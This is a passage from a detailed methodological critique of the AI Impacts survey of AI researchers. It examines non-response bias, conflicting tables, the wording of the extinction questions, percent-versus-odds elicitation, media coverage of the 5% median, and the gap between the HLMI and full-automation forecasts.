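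This rules out the simplest explanation of bias, that activists answered in large numbers and produced the 5% median, but there could still be selection among people who have thought little about AI. Two researchers might each have discussed the subject once or twice, with one feeling uneasy after trying ChatGPT and the other thinking that talk about the future of AI is mostly science fiction. Both would say they had thought about it "a little", but an invitation to a survey on "the future of AI progress" may appeal more to the first. If there are enough pairs like this, the low-thought group is itself biased, and its median of 5% cannot reveal that.

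The low-thought subgroup also provides no evidence about people like Dietterich, who has clearly thought about the subject and refused because of his views. If many researchers did the same, they are missing from the high-thought group, and the low-thought group's answers can't make up for their absence. Grace's claim that people highly concerned about AI are not responsible for the 5% median is sound. Her broader claim, that non-response bias of any kind is unlikely to have had a substantial effect, rests more on the vague invitation and the low dropout rate than on this subgroup.

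### Two tables that cannot both be right

The published figures on how much thought people had given to the subject also contain an apparent error. Grace and colleagues print two tables about it in the same appendix. One gives the percentage of each group that put the probability of an extreme outcome above 10%, and the other gives each group's median. If more than half of a group is above 10%, then the group's median must be above 10% as well. In three of the four cases, the tables break this rule:

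| Outcome and group | Share above 10% | Median | Possible together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, less thought | 68% | 10% | No |
| Extremely good, more thought | 41% | 15% | No |
| Extremely bad, less thought | 34% | 5% | Yes |
| Extremely bad, more thought | 71% | 5% | No |

The same figures appear in the preprint by Grace and colleagues, so peer review did not resolve the conflict. It may arise because the tables group people differently. The first leaves out everyone who reported "a moderate amount" of thought, and the second might include them in one of its groups, though Grace and colleagues don't say so.

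But the 71% also conflicts with the result for the whole sample. About 790 of the 1,113 people who had thought more about the subject (71%) put "extremely bad" outcomes above 10%, as did about 211 of the 621 who had thought less (34%), for a total of about 1,001. Only about 1,022 of all 2,704 respondents gave 10% or more, which leaves about 21 of the other 970, or 2%. Most of those 970 had presumably given the subject a moderate amount of thought, and it is hard to see why so few of them would be that worried when the other two groups were at 34% and 71%.

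The error is therefore most likely in the first table. Swapping its two columns would fix the row on good outcomes but not the row on bad ones, so switched labels cannot fully explain the error. The authors have posted their anonymized data, and recalculating the table from it should show what went wrong.

The problem with this table does limited damage, because the 5% median for people who had thought little comes from the extinction questions. On those questions, people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9%, which supports the authors' claim that more thought goes with somewhat greater concern. But the difference between 34% and 71% makes the connection look very strong, and it isn't reliable enough to quote until the authors have corrected or explained the table. Even a real difference would be hard to interpret, as Grace and colleagues say, because thinking about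 AI may make people worried, or worry may make them think about it.

### Measuring the bias directly

Every argument so far infers the opinions of non-respondents indirectly. A more direct method would be to persuade some of them to answer. In the FAQ, Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If AI Impacts chose the better-paid group at random and a much larger share of them responded, their answers would be closer to those of the whole field. A lower median in that group would show that the ordinary survey overstates concern. An unchanged median would be better evidence against bias than any comparison of citations.

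The 2023 payment pilot was a small experiment of this kind, with about 1,000 researchers in the paid group and another 1,000 in the unpaid one. People who answer without pay are presumably more interested in the topic, so comparing the two groups could show whether the early unpaid respondents were more worried than the paid ones. Grace and colleagues report neither the groups' response rates nor a comparison of their answers. With perhaps 150 responses in the paid group and fewer in the unpaid one, the comparison would detect a threefold selection effect more easily than a 1.37-fold one. AI Impacts would need several thousand people in each group to detect the smaller effect.

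## Whether the extinction questions were leading

The results would be misleading if the wording pushed people toward high answers, even if every invited researcher had responded. Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that AI Impacts wrote many of its questions from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In the same article, Tim van Erven complained that the survey invites speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

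These are different complaints, and "leading" can cover more than either of them. A question might make people accept a premise they doubt, suggest an idea to them, omit details they need, or combine two outcomes they would have rated differently. None of the survey's four questions about extreme outcomes has all of these defects.

### The wording of the four questions

In the overall-impact question, respondents assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity "in the long run". Only the two extreme outcomes come with examples: "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), every box starts at zero, so "extremely bad" stays at zero unless the respondent types a number.

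Each of the three extinction questions has one box, where respondents give the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause is "future AI advances" in Question 1 and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in Question 2. Question 3 repeats Question 1 and adds "within the next 100 years".

| Question | Assumes HLMI | Route to the bad outcome | Date | Bad outcome |
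|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact | Yes | None | None | "Extremely bad", with extinction as the example |
| Question 1 | No | None | None | Extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Question 2 | No | Humans fail to control AI | None | Extinction or similar disempowerment |
| Question 3 | No | None | Within 100 years | Extinction or similar disempowerment |

The overall-impact question dates from 2016. Grace (2022) explained in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that she added Questions 1 and 2 because the level of badness in the older question "seemed ambiguous in retrospect". Question 3 followed in 2023.

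### The assumption that HLMI will exist

Dietterich mainly argued that some questions require respondents to assume HLMI will be built, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could be used to support alarming conclusions. His description fits the overall-impact question and some questions about how fast technology would improve after HLMI, but not the three extinction questions.

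The survey could reasonably ask respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, since even a researcher who thinks it impossible can say what would follow if it did. But reporting the answers without that assumption can mislead. Suppose a researcher sees a 20% chance that HLMI will ever exist and, assuming it does, a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. She puts the chance of HLMI arriving and turning out extremely badly at 0.2 × 5%, or 1%. A headline saying that she sees a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity would overstate this risk fivefold. If she were certain that HLMI would exist, the headline would not overstate it. Respondents could answer "never" to the timing questions, but Grace and colleagues do not report how many did, so the size of the overstatement is unknown.

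If assuming that HLMI exists were responsible for the high figures, respondents should have given lower answers to the extinction questions, which don't make that assumption. Their answers were higher, with a mean of 9% on the overall-impact question and between 14.4% and 19.4% on the extinction questions. However, everyone answered the overall-impact question first, so they had already imagined a world with HLMI, which may have made such a world seem more likely.

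Dietterich's claim that almost any result would support alarming conclusions is too strong. Respondents could answer zero, and a quarter of them did on the overall-impact question in 2022. If most had, the headline would have been that the typical AI researcher sees no chance of extinction. But he is right about positive numbers, since even a median of 1% would be alarming if people took it at face value.

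### The effect of naming extinction

All four questions mention extinction, and this is probably what most people mean when they call the survey leading. The simplest way to lead people is to mention something they would not have thought of. If a survey asks homeowners how likely a meteorite is to hit their roof, some will give the possibility more weight than they otherwise would, because a researcher apparently considers it worth asking about.

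The overall-impact question mentions extinction in a fairly restrained way, as an example of one of five outcomes, and respondents can just as easily put their probability on an extremely good one. The examples for the two extremes don't quite match, however. Human extinction is a definite event and about as bad as anything could be, while "rapid growth in human flourishing" is vague and might describe a good century. Offering five outcomes could also affect the answers, because people with no opinion tend to spread their probability evenly over the options they see, which here would give each outcome 20%. The mean for "extremely bad" was less than half of that, so most respondents were not simply dividing their probability evenly.

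The extinction questions include no good outcome to balance the bad one. AI Impacts' main defense is that the wording barely affects the answers. Grace notes in the FAQ that the medians for all four questions were 5% or 10%, and calls the finding of at least 5% "robust across question variants".

This is good evidence that the result does not depend on the details that vary, such as the date. It is no evidence about the word "extinction", because all four questions contain it. Suppose each answer is the sum of what the person believes, the effect of seeing the word, and the effect of everything else in the question:

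answer = belief + effect of "extinction" + effect of the remaining wording.

Comparing the questions with one another can show only the effects of wording that differs between them. If the word "extinction" added four percentage points to every answer, the four medians would be just as close together as if it added nothing. To measure the word's effect, AI Impacts would need a question without it, such as an open-ended one about AI's long-term effects.

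Answers can also differ when their medians are similar. Nearly everyone answered both the overall-impact question and one of the extinction questions, yet the mean for Question 1 was 16.2%, compared with 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes. This gap is far too large to be random error, and its direction is odd because anyone who gives extremely bad outcomes 9%, assuming HLMI exists, should normally give no more than 9% to extinction or disempowerment by AI. A higher answer makes sense only if the person thinks AI weaker than HLMI could end humanity, or doesn't count disempowerment as extremely bad.

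The format is a more likely reason. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found in the 1990s that people give an outcome less probability when its alternatives are spelled out. In the overall-impact question, respondents divide 100% between that outcome and four others. In Question 1, they have to think of the alternatives themselves, and some may think mostly about the catastrophe. If so, Question 1's single-box format raised the answers, at least among people who were already somewhat worried. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, but the median was 5% on both questions, so the headline figure is the same either way.

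Grace also says in the FAQ that half of the respondents rated more everyday risks before the extinction questions. She uses this to rebut the claim that people quit because the survey was all about existential risk, and it does rebut that claim. It is weaker as a defense of the wording, because the eleven scenarios they rated also included dangerous groups making engineered viruses and a powerful AI system with badly set goals causing a catastrophe. Someone who had just read those might give extinction a higher probability.

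Grace and colleagues could check this without running another survey. The software randomly chose who saw the list first, so the two halves should give similar answers to the overall-impact question unless the list affected them. With about 1,350 people in each half, a difference of four percentage points in the share giving at least 5% would be unlikely to arise by chance. The team does not report this comparison.

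Grace also says that her team tested the questions by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant. According to Grace and colleagues, they tested the new questions on AI researchers and students. Interviews like these are good at catching confusion, and would probably reveal if someone thought "disempowerment" meant losing a job. But they are poor at showing whether the wording swayed someone's answer, because people rarely notice that a word has influenced them.

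The survey properly tested the effect of an added example once, in a question about how much society should prioritize AI safety research. Everyone asked this question saw the same four examples of such research, and a random half also saw a fifth, about measuring and reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. This suggests that one more example in a list does not easily sway AI researchers, but the result may not carry over to a question where extinction is the only example of a bad outcome.

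### No mechanism, capability or date

Dietterich thinks AI Impacts asks respondents to take too much for granted, while van Erven thinks it tells them too little. He says the survey does not specify how humanity would go extinct, what the hypothetical AI could do, or when it could do it.

He is partly wrong about capability, because the overall-impact question concerns HLMI, which has a demanding definition. But the extinction questions refer only to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", and respondents have to decide what those are. He is right that the questions give no date, except for Question 3, and no mechanism, except for Question 2, which mentions an "inability to control" AI but gives little detail.

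Because Question 1 gives no date, two people with identical beliefs could in principle give very different answers. Someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of ending humanity in each century could answer 2% if she is thinking of the next century, or about 18% if she is thinking of the next thousand years.

Adding a time limit had only a modest effect. The mean was 16.2% on Question 1 and 14.4% on Question 3, and the shares giving at least 10% were 47% and 41%. The difference in shares is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real. It is also in the expected direction, since an event cannot be more likely within 100 years than at any time. The results could mean either that most respondents think nearly all the danger lies in the next century or that many of them paid little attention to the time limit.

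The lack of a mechanism is harder to call a defect. If AI Impacts wants the total probability of extinction from AI, its question has to cover every route, even ones that nobody has thought of, and a question about one detailed scenario would leave out the rest. Van Erven's point is more persuasive as a criticism of the answers, because a person who cannot describe any route to extinction has little basis for choosing between 1% and 10%. Asking respondents to describe the most likely route would show how many had one in mind.

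The survey did cover particular mechanisms in other questions. Some respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system pursuing a slightly wrong objective could do great damage because "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of them called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they rated its importance, not the probability that it would lead to extinction, so their answers can't supply what the extinction questions left out.

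Question 2 was the only one that named a mechanism, and its answers were the highest. If vagueness had produced the high figures, naming a mechanism should have lowered them.

### Extinction or disempowerment

The extinction questions combine two outcomes with "or". One is human extinction, and the other is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, perhaps with billions of people still alive. The combined probability can't be lower than the probability of extinction alone, and it may be much higher. A researcher might give extinction 0.5% and permanent rule by machines 6%, and so answer 6.5%. A journalist who reports that answer as the chance that AI wipes out humanity is giving a figure thirteen times the researcher's estimate for extinction.

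Grace explains in the FAQ that she broadened the outcome to cover scenarios that would effectively be the end of humanity, even if some people survived. That is a reasonable thing to ask about, but respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as "similarly permanent and severe". Some might include a comfortable life in which machines make all the important decisions, and others might include only something close to slavery.

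She lists this among the survey's most serious limitations. It is unclear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and she sees some evidence that the share is small. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about other things. She also warns that "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does, so shortening the phrase could mislead readers about both what respondents fear and how much.

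Grace was less cautious in 2022, when she concluded from the new questions that people who gave high answers to the overall-impact question were "not just catastrophizing merely disastrous AI outcomes". In the journal version, Grace and colleagues similarly take the close medians to suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people imagined may have involved extinction or similar disempowerment.

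The argument depends on the two kinds of question measuring the same thing, and the changes from 2022 to 2023 give some reason to doubt that they do. The mean for "extremely bad" fell by five points, while the mean for Question 1 rose by half a point. Even with the small 2022 sample, a five-point fall on Question 1 would be outside the margin of error. If respondents had the same outcomes in mind for both questions, the two means should have moved roughly together.

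The ambiguity does not make the wording leading in the usual sense, because nothing in it encourages people to exaggerate their beliefs. But because the extinction questions also cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the answers give only an upper limit for extinction itself, and an accurate summary should include that phrase.

### Why Question 2 drew higher answers than Question 1

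Extinction because people cannot control advanced AI (Question 2) is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances (Question 1). AI could also cause extinction in other ways, such as terrorists using it to design a virus. The event in Question 2 therefore cannot be more probable than the event in Question 1. Yet the median answer was 10% on Question 2 and 5% on Question 1, and 51% of respondents gave at least 10% on Question 2, compared with 47% on Question 1.

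AI Impacts noticed this discrepancy in 2022, when the medians were the same as in 2023. Grace wrote that the median for failure to control AI was "weirdly more" than the median for AI in general, and suggested this might be because different people answered the two questions and the median was close to the boundary between 5% and 10%. On its results page for the 2022 survey, AI Impacts named two possible causes, noise and the representativeness heuristic, which is the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture.

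Grace's remark about the boundary explains why the gap between the medians looks so large. Few respondents choose anything between 5% and 10%, so a difference of four percentage points between the groups can double the median. If 47% of a group answers 10% or more, the median is 5%, and if 51% does, it is 10%.

Whether those four points are themselves noise is a matter of arithmetic. With 1,321 answers to Question 1 and 661 to Question 2, the standard error of the difference is

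√(0.47 × 0.53 / 1,321 + 0.51 × 0.49 / 661) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. The gap is about 1.7 standard errors. If the two questions really drew the same answers, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about one time in eleven. That is suggestive but falls short of the usual standard of about two standard errors, and rounding in the published shares means that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.1.

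The means are a more sensitive test because they use the size of every answer. In 2023 they were 16.2% and 19.4%, a gap of 3.2 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. The 2022 gap was 4.8 points in the same direction, but only about 1.8 standard errors because there were so few answers. Combining the two waves gives a gap of roughly 3.5 points, a little more than three standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 tries, so it is an unlikely explanation, although the calculation ignores people who may have taken both surveys. The real gap is wider than it looks, because a narrower question should have drawn lower answers.

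The representativeness heuristic fits better. In an experiment that Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though every such flood in California is also a flood in North America. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. An added detail makes an event less likely, but people often judge the event more likely because the detail can make it easier to picture.

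In a related effect, which psychologists call unpacking, people give a general category a higher probability when they see its parts. For example, their estimate for death from natural causes is lower than the sum of their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes. "Future AI advances" is a general category, and respondents may not think of all the routes it includes, whereas machines escaping human control is a familiar film plot. Unpacking alone predicts only that the estimates for the parts will add up to more than the estimate for the whole. Here a single part got a higher answer than the whole, so the detail must also have made the story more convincing.

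The wording of Question 2 also allows a more innocent explanation. Someone reading quickly could take "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as a given and estimate how likely it is to cause extinction. The probability of extinction if humans lose control can easily be higher than the probability of extinction from AI in general, so this respondent could give a higher answer without making an error of reasoning, because they were answering a different question. Question 2 would then also contain a hidden assumption, and a bigger one than Dietterich found in the overall-impact question.

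Whichever of these explanations is right, the wording changed the answers by a few points in a direction it shouldn't have. This is the best evidence in the survey that its extinction questions can lead people, but it doesn't fit either critic's argument well, because the higher answers came from adding a mechanism, not from leaving one out. It also weakens Grace's argument in the FAQ that if people give at least 5% to extinction within 100 years, or by a particular route, the group must think the total risk is at least 5%. By the same reasoning, the 10% median on Question 2 would put the total risk at 10% or more, but the people who were asked about the total risk gave a median of 5%. The inference works only if respondents give broader events higher probabilities, which they didn't do here. The 5% median on Question 1 doesn't depend on this argument, because those respondents answered the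 general question directly.

### A split-sample test

Comparing different surveys is a poor way to measure the effect of wording, because the people differ too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University using a question adapted from Question 1. Before the event, the median answer was in the range from 40% to 60%. The organizers had added the word "unimpeded" and replaced the blank box with ranges. But the audience had also chosen to attend an event on AI risk, and more than two years had passed since the 2023 survey, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference between the two surveys' results came from the wording.

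AI Impacts could avoid this problem by giving different wordings to random halves of its sample, as it already does for the timing questions. One half would get the overall-impact question as it stands, and the other would get it without the two examples. In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5%, so the extinction example would have to add about eight percentage points to that share for the true median to be below 5%. With 1,350 people in each half, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points, so the team would almost certainly detect an eight-point effect.

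A lower share in the group without examples would show that mentioning extinction leads people to give higher answers. A similar share would be harder to interpret, because without the example some people would count a long depression or a major war as "extremely bad", which could hide any effect of mentioning extinction.

AI Impacts could test whether Question 1 was leading by reversing it without changing the event it describes. One group of respondents would give the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and a second group would give the probability that they do not. Someone who answers 5% to the first version should answer 95% to the second. If the reversed version had a median of 99%, most of the 5% median on Question 1 would be due to the wording. If it had a median of 95%, critics could no longer attribute the result to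 the question's emphasis on catastrophe. A third group could be asked about extinction alone, which would show how much of the probability comes from disempowerment.

AI Impacts already has enough respondents for all of this. Keeping the old wording for one group would also preserve the comparison with earlier waves, which is the team's reason for not changing the questions.

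## What an answer of 5 percent means

Even when a question is fair, the answer may misstate what the respondent believes, because few people ever have to put a number on very unlikely events. A researcher who thinks extinction from AI is about as likely as winning a lottery might type "5" because it looks small on a scale from 0 to 100. If enough respondents did this, the 5% median greatly overstates the risk they see. Grace discusses this objection in AI Impacts' FAQ, largely because of one experiment.

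### The experiment behind the objection

The experiment grew out of a forecasting contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament ran from June through October 2022 and brought together experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. For comparison, Ezra Karger and his colleagues at the institute surveyed 912 college graduates and published the results in their 2023 report on the tournament.

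The graduates first answered in percentages. In a follow-up survey, Karger's team showed participants from the same sample ten events with their odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then answered by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Event by 2100 | Median in percent | Median in odds | Ratio |
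|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both ratios are nearly six orders of magnitude. Dividing the AI researchers' median answer of 5% by 600,000 would give about 1 in 12 million.

The team changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which mattered. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone trying to express a given level of worry might therefore choose a higher number in percent than in odds, but it's very unlikely to be 600,000 times higher. The examples may have had a larger effect. Both medians in odds are close to the example of 1 in 10 million for the future president, and people without an estimate of their own may have picked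 a number near it. To separate the two effects, one group could see the same rare events in percent, while another answered in odds after seeing only common events.

It is also unclear which answers are closer to the truth. Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of extinction from an asteroid or comet in the next century is about 1 in a million. The graduates' 1 in 15 million was meant to cover every cause of extinction, including asteroids, so it looks too low.

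Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a more general reason to distrust tiny estimates. An estimate is only as good as the argument behind it, and the argument may be flawed. The full probability is

P(extinction) = P(argument sound) × P(extinction if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(extinction if flawed).

Suppose someone's argument implies a risk of 1 in 30 million, but she thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, in which case she would put the risk at 1%. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times her original figure. This counts against the graduates' odds, but it doesn't support the survey's median of 5%, which is still far higher.

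Morris (2023) explains in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat unlikely events as impossible, but overweight them once asked about them. If so, simply asking AI researchers about extinction may raise their estimates.

The institute planned to test whether top forecasters can judge tiny probabilities consistently, and accurately in simulated worlds where the right answer is known. It was also testing new ways of asking about such probabilities, and one idea was to ask people whether a risk is higher or lower than that of a lightning strike. In late 2025 one of its researchers said it was also testing framing effects in its newer forecasting panel. But no repeat of the 1-in-X experiment, on AI researchers or anyone else, appears to have come out by October 2026.

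### Grace's replies

In the journal version, Grace and colleagues accept that "a similar effect might apply to our participants", although they think the participants' expertise in AI and quantitative training may protect them from shifts this large. In the FAQ, Grace argues that the effect is unlikely to be a big issue.

She first argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, but who feels they should enter a whole number, would naturally enter 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5. She accepts that many of the zeros and ones in the data probably stand for tiny fractions, but these answers are below the median anyway.

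This argument works for people who have a number in mind and round it. It works less well for people who only feel that extinction is very unlikely and look for a matching place on the scale. The college graduates could also have entered 0 or 1, but their median for extinction from any cause was 5%. Unless the odds format distorted their later answers, many of them did what Grace finds hard to imagine.

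Grace and colleagues may also have turned a few small answers into larger ones when they prepared the data. They recorded "<20" as 20, for example, so someone who typed "<5" to mean "hardly any chance" would count as a 5. They don't report how often this happened, and it was probably rare.

Grace also asks whether 10% means less than 2%, and what 50% means, if 5% really means less than 1%. Many respondents gave these higher answers, and they can't all have been trying to express a minuscule chance. On Question 1, 47% answered 10% or more. Even if everyone who answered less than 10% had meant zero, the mean would still be at least about 11%, down from 16.2%.

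The median is less protected, because it would be zero in that case. Grace thinks it would be strange if many researchers truly believed the risk was above 10% but few believed it was around 5%. It would be a little strange, but a field divided between people who find the idea absurd and people who take it seriously could produce that pattern. Some high answers may not be real estimates either. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found in 1999 that people sometimes answer 50% when they mean they have no idea.

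She also replies that the effect is extreme and surprising and that, as far as she knows, it has turned up only once. This is a good reason to doubt the factor of 600,000, but a weaker reason to think the effect doesn't occur in AI researchers, since nobody seems to have tested them. She adds that even if the effect were real and widespread, someone would still have to show that answers given as odds were more reliable than answers given as percentages. She is right, though the reliability of the percentages is uncertain too. When answers in the two formats differ this much, at least one set is badly wrong, and the experiment can't show which.

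Finally, Grace argues that if examples of rare events reliably lowered people's estimates, people who had thought longer about AI should give lower numbers, because they would have come across such examples. In the survey, those people gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. But thinking about AI is not the same as practice with small probabilities. Someone who reads a lot about AI risk is more likely to see other people's estimates of 5% or 10% than the odds of dying from lightning.

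The tournament itself offers better support for her. Its specialists spent four months debating with superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other. Even the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38%, was more than 100,000 times the graduates' 1 in 30 million. Experienced forecasters evidently don't arrive at odds of one in many millions on their own, although nobody gave them the list of rare events.

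AI Impacts could test this directly and cheaply on AI researchers by asking a few hundred randomly chosen respondents to answer Question 1 in odds. Even an effect thousands of times smaller than the one in the experiment would be obvious.

### How round numbers move the median

The objection could undermine the 5% figure even if it applied to only some respondents. On the overall-impact question, about 540 people gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5% but less than 10%. If about 211 of them, or two in five, had really meant something below 5%, the median would be below 5% too. For the median to fall to one in a million, those 211 people and all 1,141 who answered below 5% would have to have meant something that small.

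The median is also sensitive in the other direction. Because respondents cluster on round numbers, it jumps straight from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. The number of people who would have to switch between 5% and 10% to cause this jump, or reverse it, follows from the published shares:

| Question | Share giving at least 10% | Median | Switches needed to change the median |
|---|---|---|---|
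| Overall impact | 38% | 5% | about 330 of 2,704, up to 10% |
| Question 1 | 47% | 5% | about 40 of 1,321, up to 10% |
| Question 2 | 51% | 10% | about 7 of 661, down to 5% |
| Question 3 | 41% | 5% | about 60 of 655, up to 10% |

If 40 people changed their answer to Question 1 from 5% to 10%, the median would double, but the mean would rise by only 0.15 percentage points. A repeat of the survey could therefore lead to the headline "Researchers' estimate of extinction risk doubles" when only 3% of respondents had changed their minds.

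Clustering also makes small differences in wording important. The abstract of the journal version gives the shares of respondents who answered "at least" 10%, but the section on extinction gives the same shares for "greater than" 10%. The abstract must be right, because the median answer to Question 2 was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% had answered more than 10%.

### From the median to the headline

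Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, from January 2024, opens with a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". Only Question 2 asked about losing control of AI, and its median was 10%. Gizmodo's opening sentence combines the cause from that question with the median from the others. It also leaves out disempowerment, which the extinction questions counted along with extinction.

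Reporting only that "researchers say 5%" also leaves out most of the spread of opinion. On the overall-impact question, about 42% of respondents gave less than 5%, 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave 10% or more, so the phrase describes at most a fifth of them. Gizmodo calls uncertainty the overwhelming feeling and quotes the authors' warning that such predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. But it understates the concern among optimists, reporting that roughly half of them saw a "non-zero possibility" of extinction, when 48% of them gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least 5%. The error may come from the preprint's description of 5% or more as a "nontrivial possibility". Non-zero answers were more common, since 64% of all respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcomes.

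The most misleading change is presenting an opinion as a risk. "Researchers say there's a 5% chance" sounds as if the field had studied the evidence and agreed on a figure. The median shows only that at least half of the respondents answered 5% or more. A single estimate can vary widely depending on how the answers are combined. On Question 1, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a journalist using the mean could have reported a 16% chance from the same answers.

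## What the distant timeline questions measure

Apart from the 5% for extinction, the survey's best-known result is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. A skeptic can object that this date has no clear meaning because the event is decades away and loosely defined. HLMI covers "every task", and respondents have to decide whether a single task that machines can't do would rule it out. For the 39 narrower tasks, Grace and colleagues define "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced labs could build the system in under a year if it chose to. For HLMI, they give only the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

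If respondents imagine different events, averaging their dates doesn't produce a forecast of any one of them. Researchers in this survey also gave different dates when the question changed in a way that shouldn't matter, an inconsistency that anyone can check now, long before the dates themselves can be checked.

### Every task or every occupation

HLMI is defined in terms of tasks and FAOL in terms of occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Respondents to the 2023 survey put FAOL in 2116, 69 years after HLMI. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the gap was still 56 years in the 2024 wave and remained unexplained.

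The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether researchers really expect to have AI that does everything better than people and then leave it unused for several generations. The two dates would imply that if they were a single forecast, but no respondent gave both. According to the AI Impacts results page, some participants got the HLMI question and others the FAOL question. Since the questions were assigned at random, the two groups should have had similar opinions, and the difference must come mainly from the questions.

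The statistics did not create the gap either. Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers separately for the two formats in which the survey asks about timing. These are the medians:

| Milestone | Fixed-probabilities group: years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Fixed-years group: chance within 10 years, 20 years and the longest period |
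|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10%, 30% and 50% (40 years) |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0%, 2% and 10% (50 years) |

In the fixed-years group, the median chance of arrival within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Choosing a different curve or average could not make those two answers agree.

### Possible causes of the gap

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and name several differences between the questions that might explain it, but they write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts."

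The most obvious difference is between tasks and occupations. People may not think of a job as a bundle of tasks. "Task" might suggest translating a page or writing some code, whereas "surgeon" suggests a person whom patients trust and a court can hold responsible. Respondents are supposed to ignore adoption, but that may be harder when the question is about jobs. The answers about single jobs support this explanation. On the authors' chart of milestones, the dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers also fall after the date for HLMI, although HLMI would include everything those jobs involve. Respondents gave those dates before they reached the question about full automation, so asking about even one occupation seems to produce later dates.

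The questions just before FAOL may have pushed its date back further. Respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and estimated a date for that too. To be consistent, they had to date FAOL at least as late as the hardest job they had considered. Respondents answered the HLMI question without first being asked for difficult cases, and someone who judges "every task" by a few typical tasks will tend to answer too early. This is the unpacking effect in reverse, since listing everything that must happen before a milestone is reached makes it seem further off. If this is the main cause of the gap, the FAOL answers are more carefully considered, and there is more reason to distrust the well-known 2047 date for HLMI.

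The third difference is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People who got the FAOL question could allow for a war or an economic collapse. When Adamczewski reran the original method, HLMI reached 50% in 2047, but FAOL had reached only 20% by 2051. For disruption to explain the whole gap, respondents would have had to expect it to delay FAOL past 2051 in at least 60% of the cases in which FAOL would otherwise have arrived by then (1 − 20/50). Researchers are unlikely to have expected that much disruption, since 68% of them thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones. The condition probably accounts for only a small part of the gap.

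AI Impacts could separate these causes with an experiment. One random group would get the FAOL question without the questions about single jobs, another would get it with the condition about disruption, and a third would get HLMI and FAOL on the same page. The third group would be the most interesting, because its members would have to notice the conflict and either resolve it or explain why they think there isn't one.

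*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews several explanations and finds none completely satisfactory, but allows that a few may work together. It also raises the more basic possibility that most AI researchers have no clear and self-consistent predictions about the future of AI. In that case, respondents would have no settled opinion to report on either question and would work out a date on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

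A rough cross-check fits the earlier date better. Respondents also reported how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. At the same rate of progress, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But Grace and colleagues warn that there is no clear relation between the progress of separate areas and the arrival of machines that can do everything.

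### Asking for a year or for a probability

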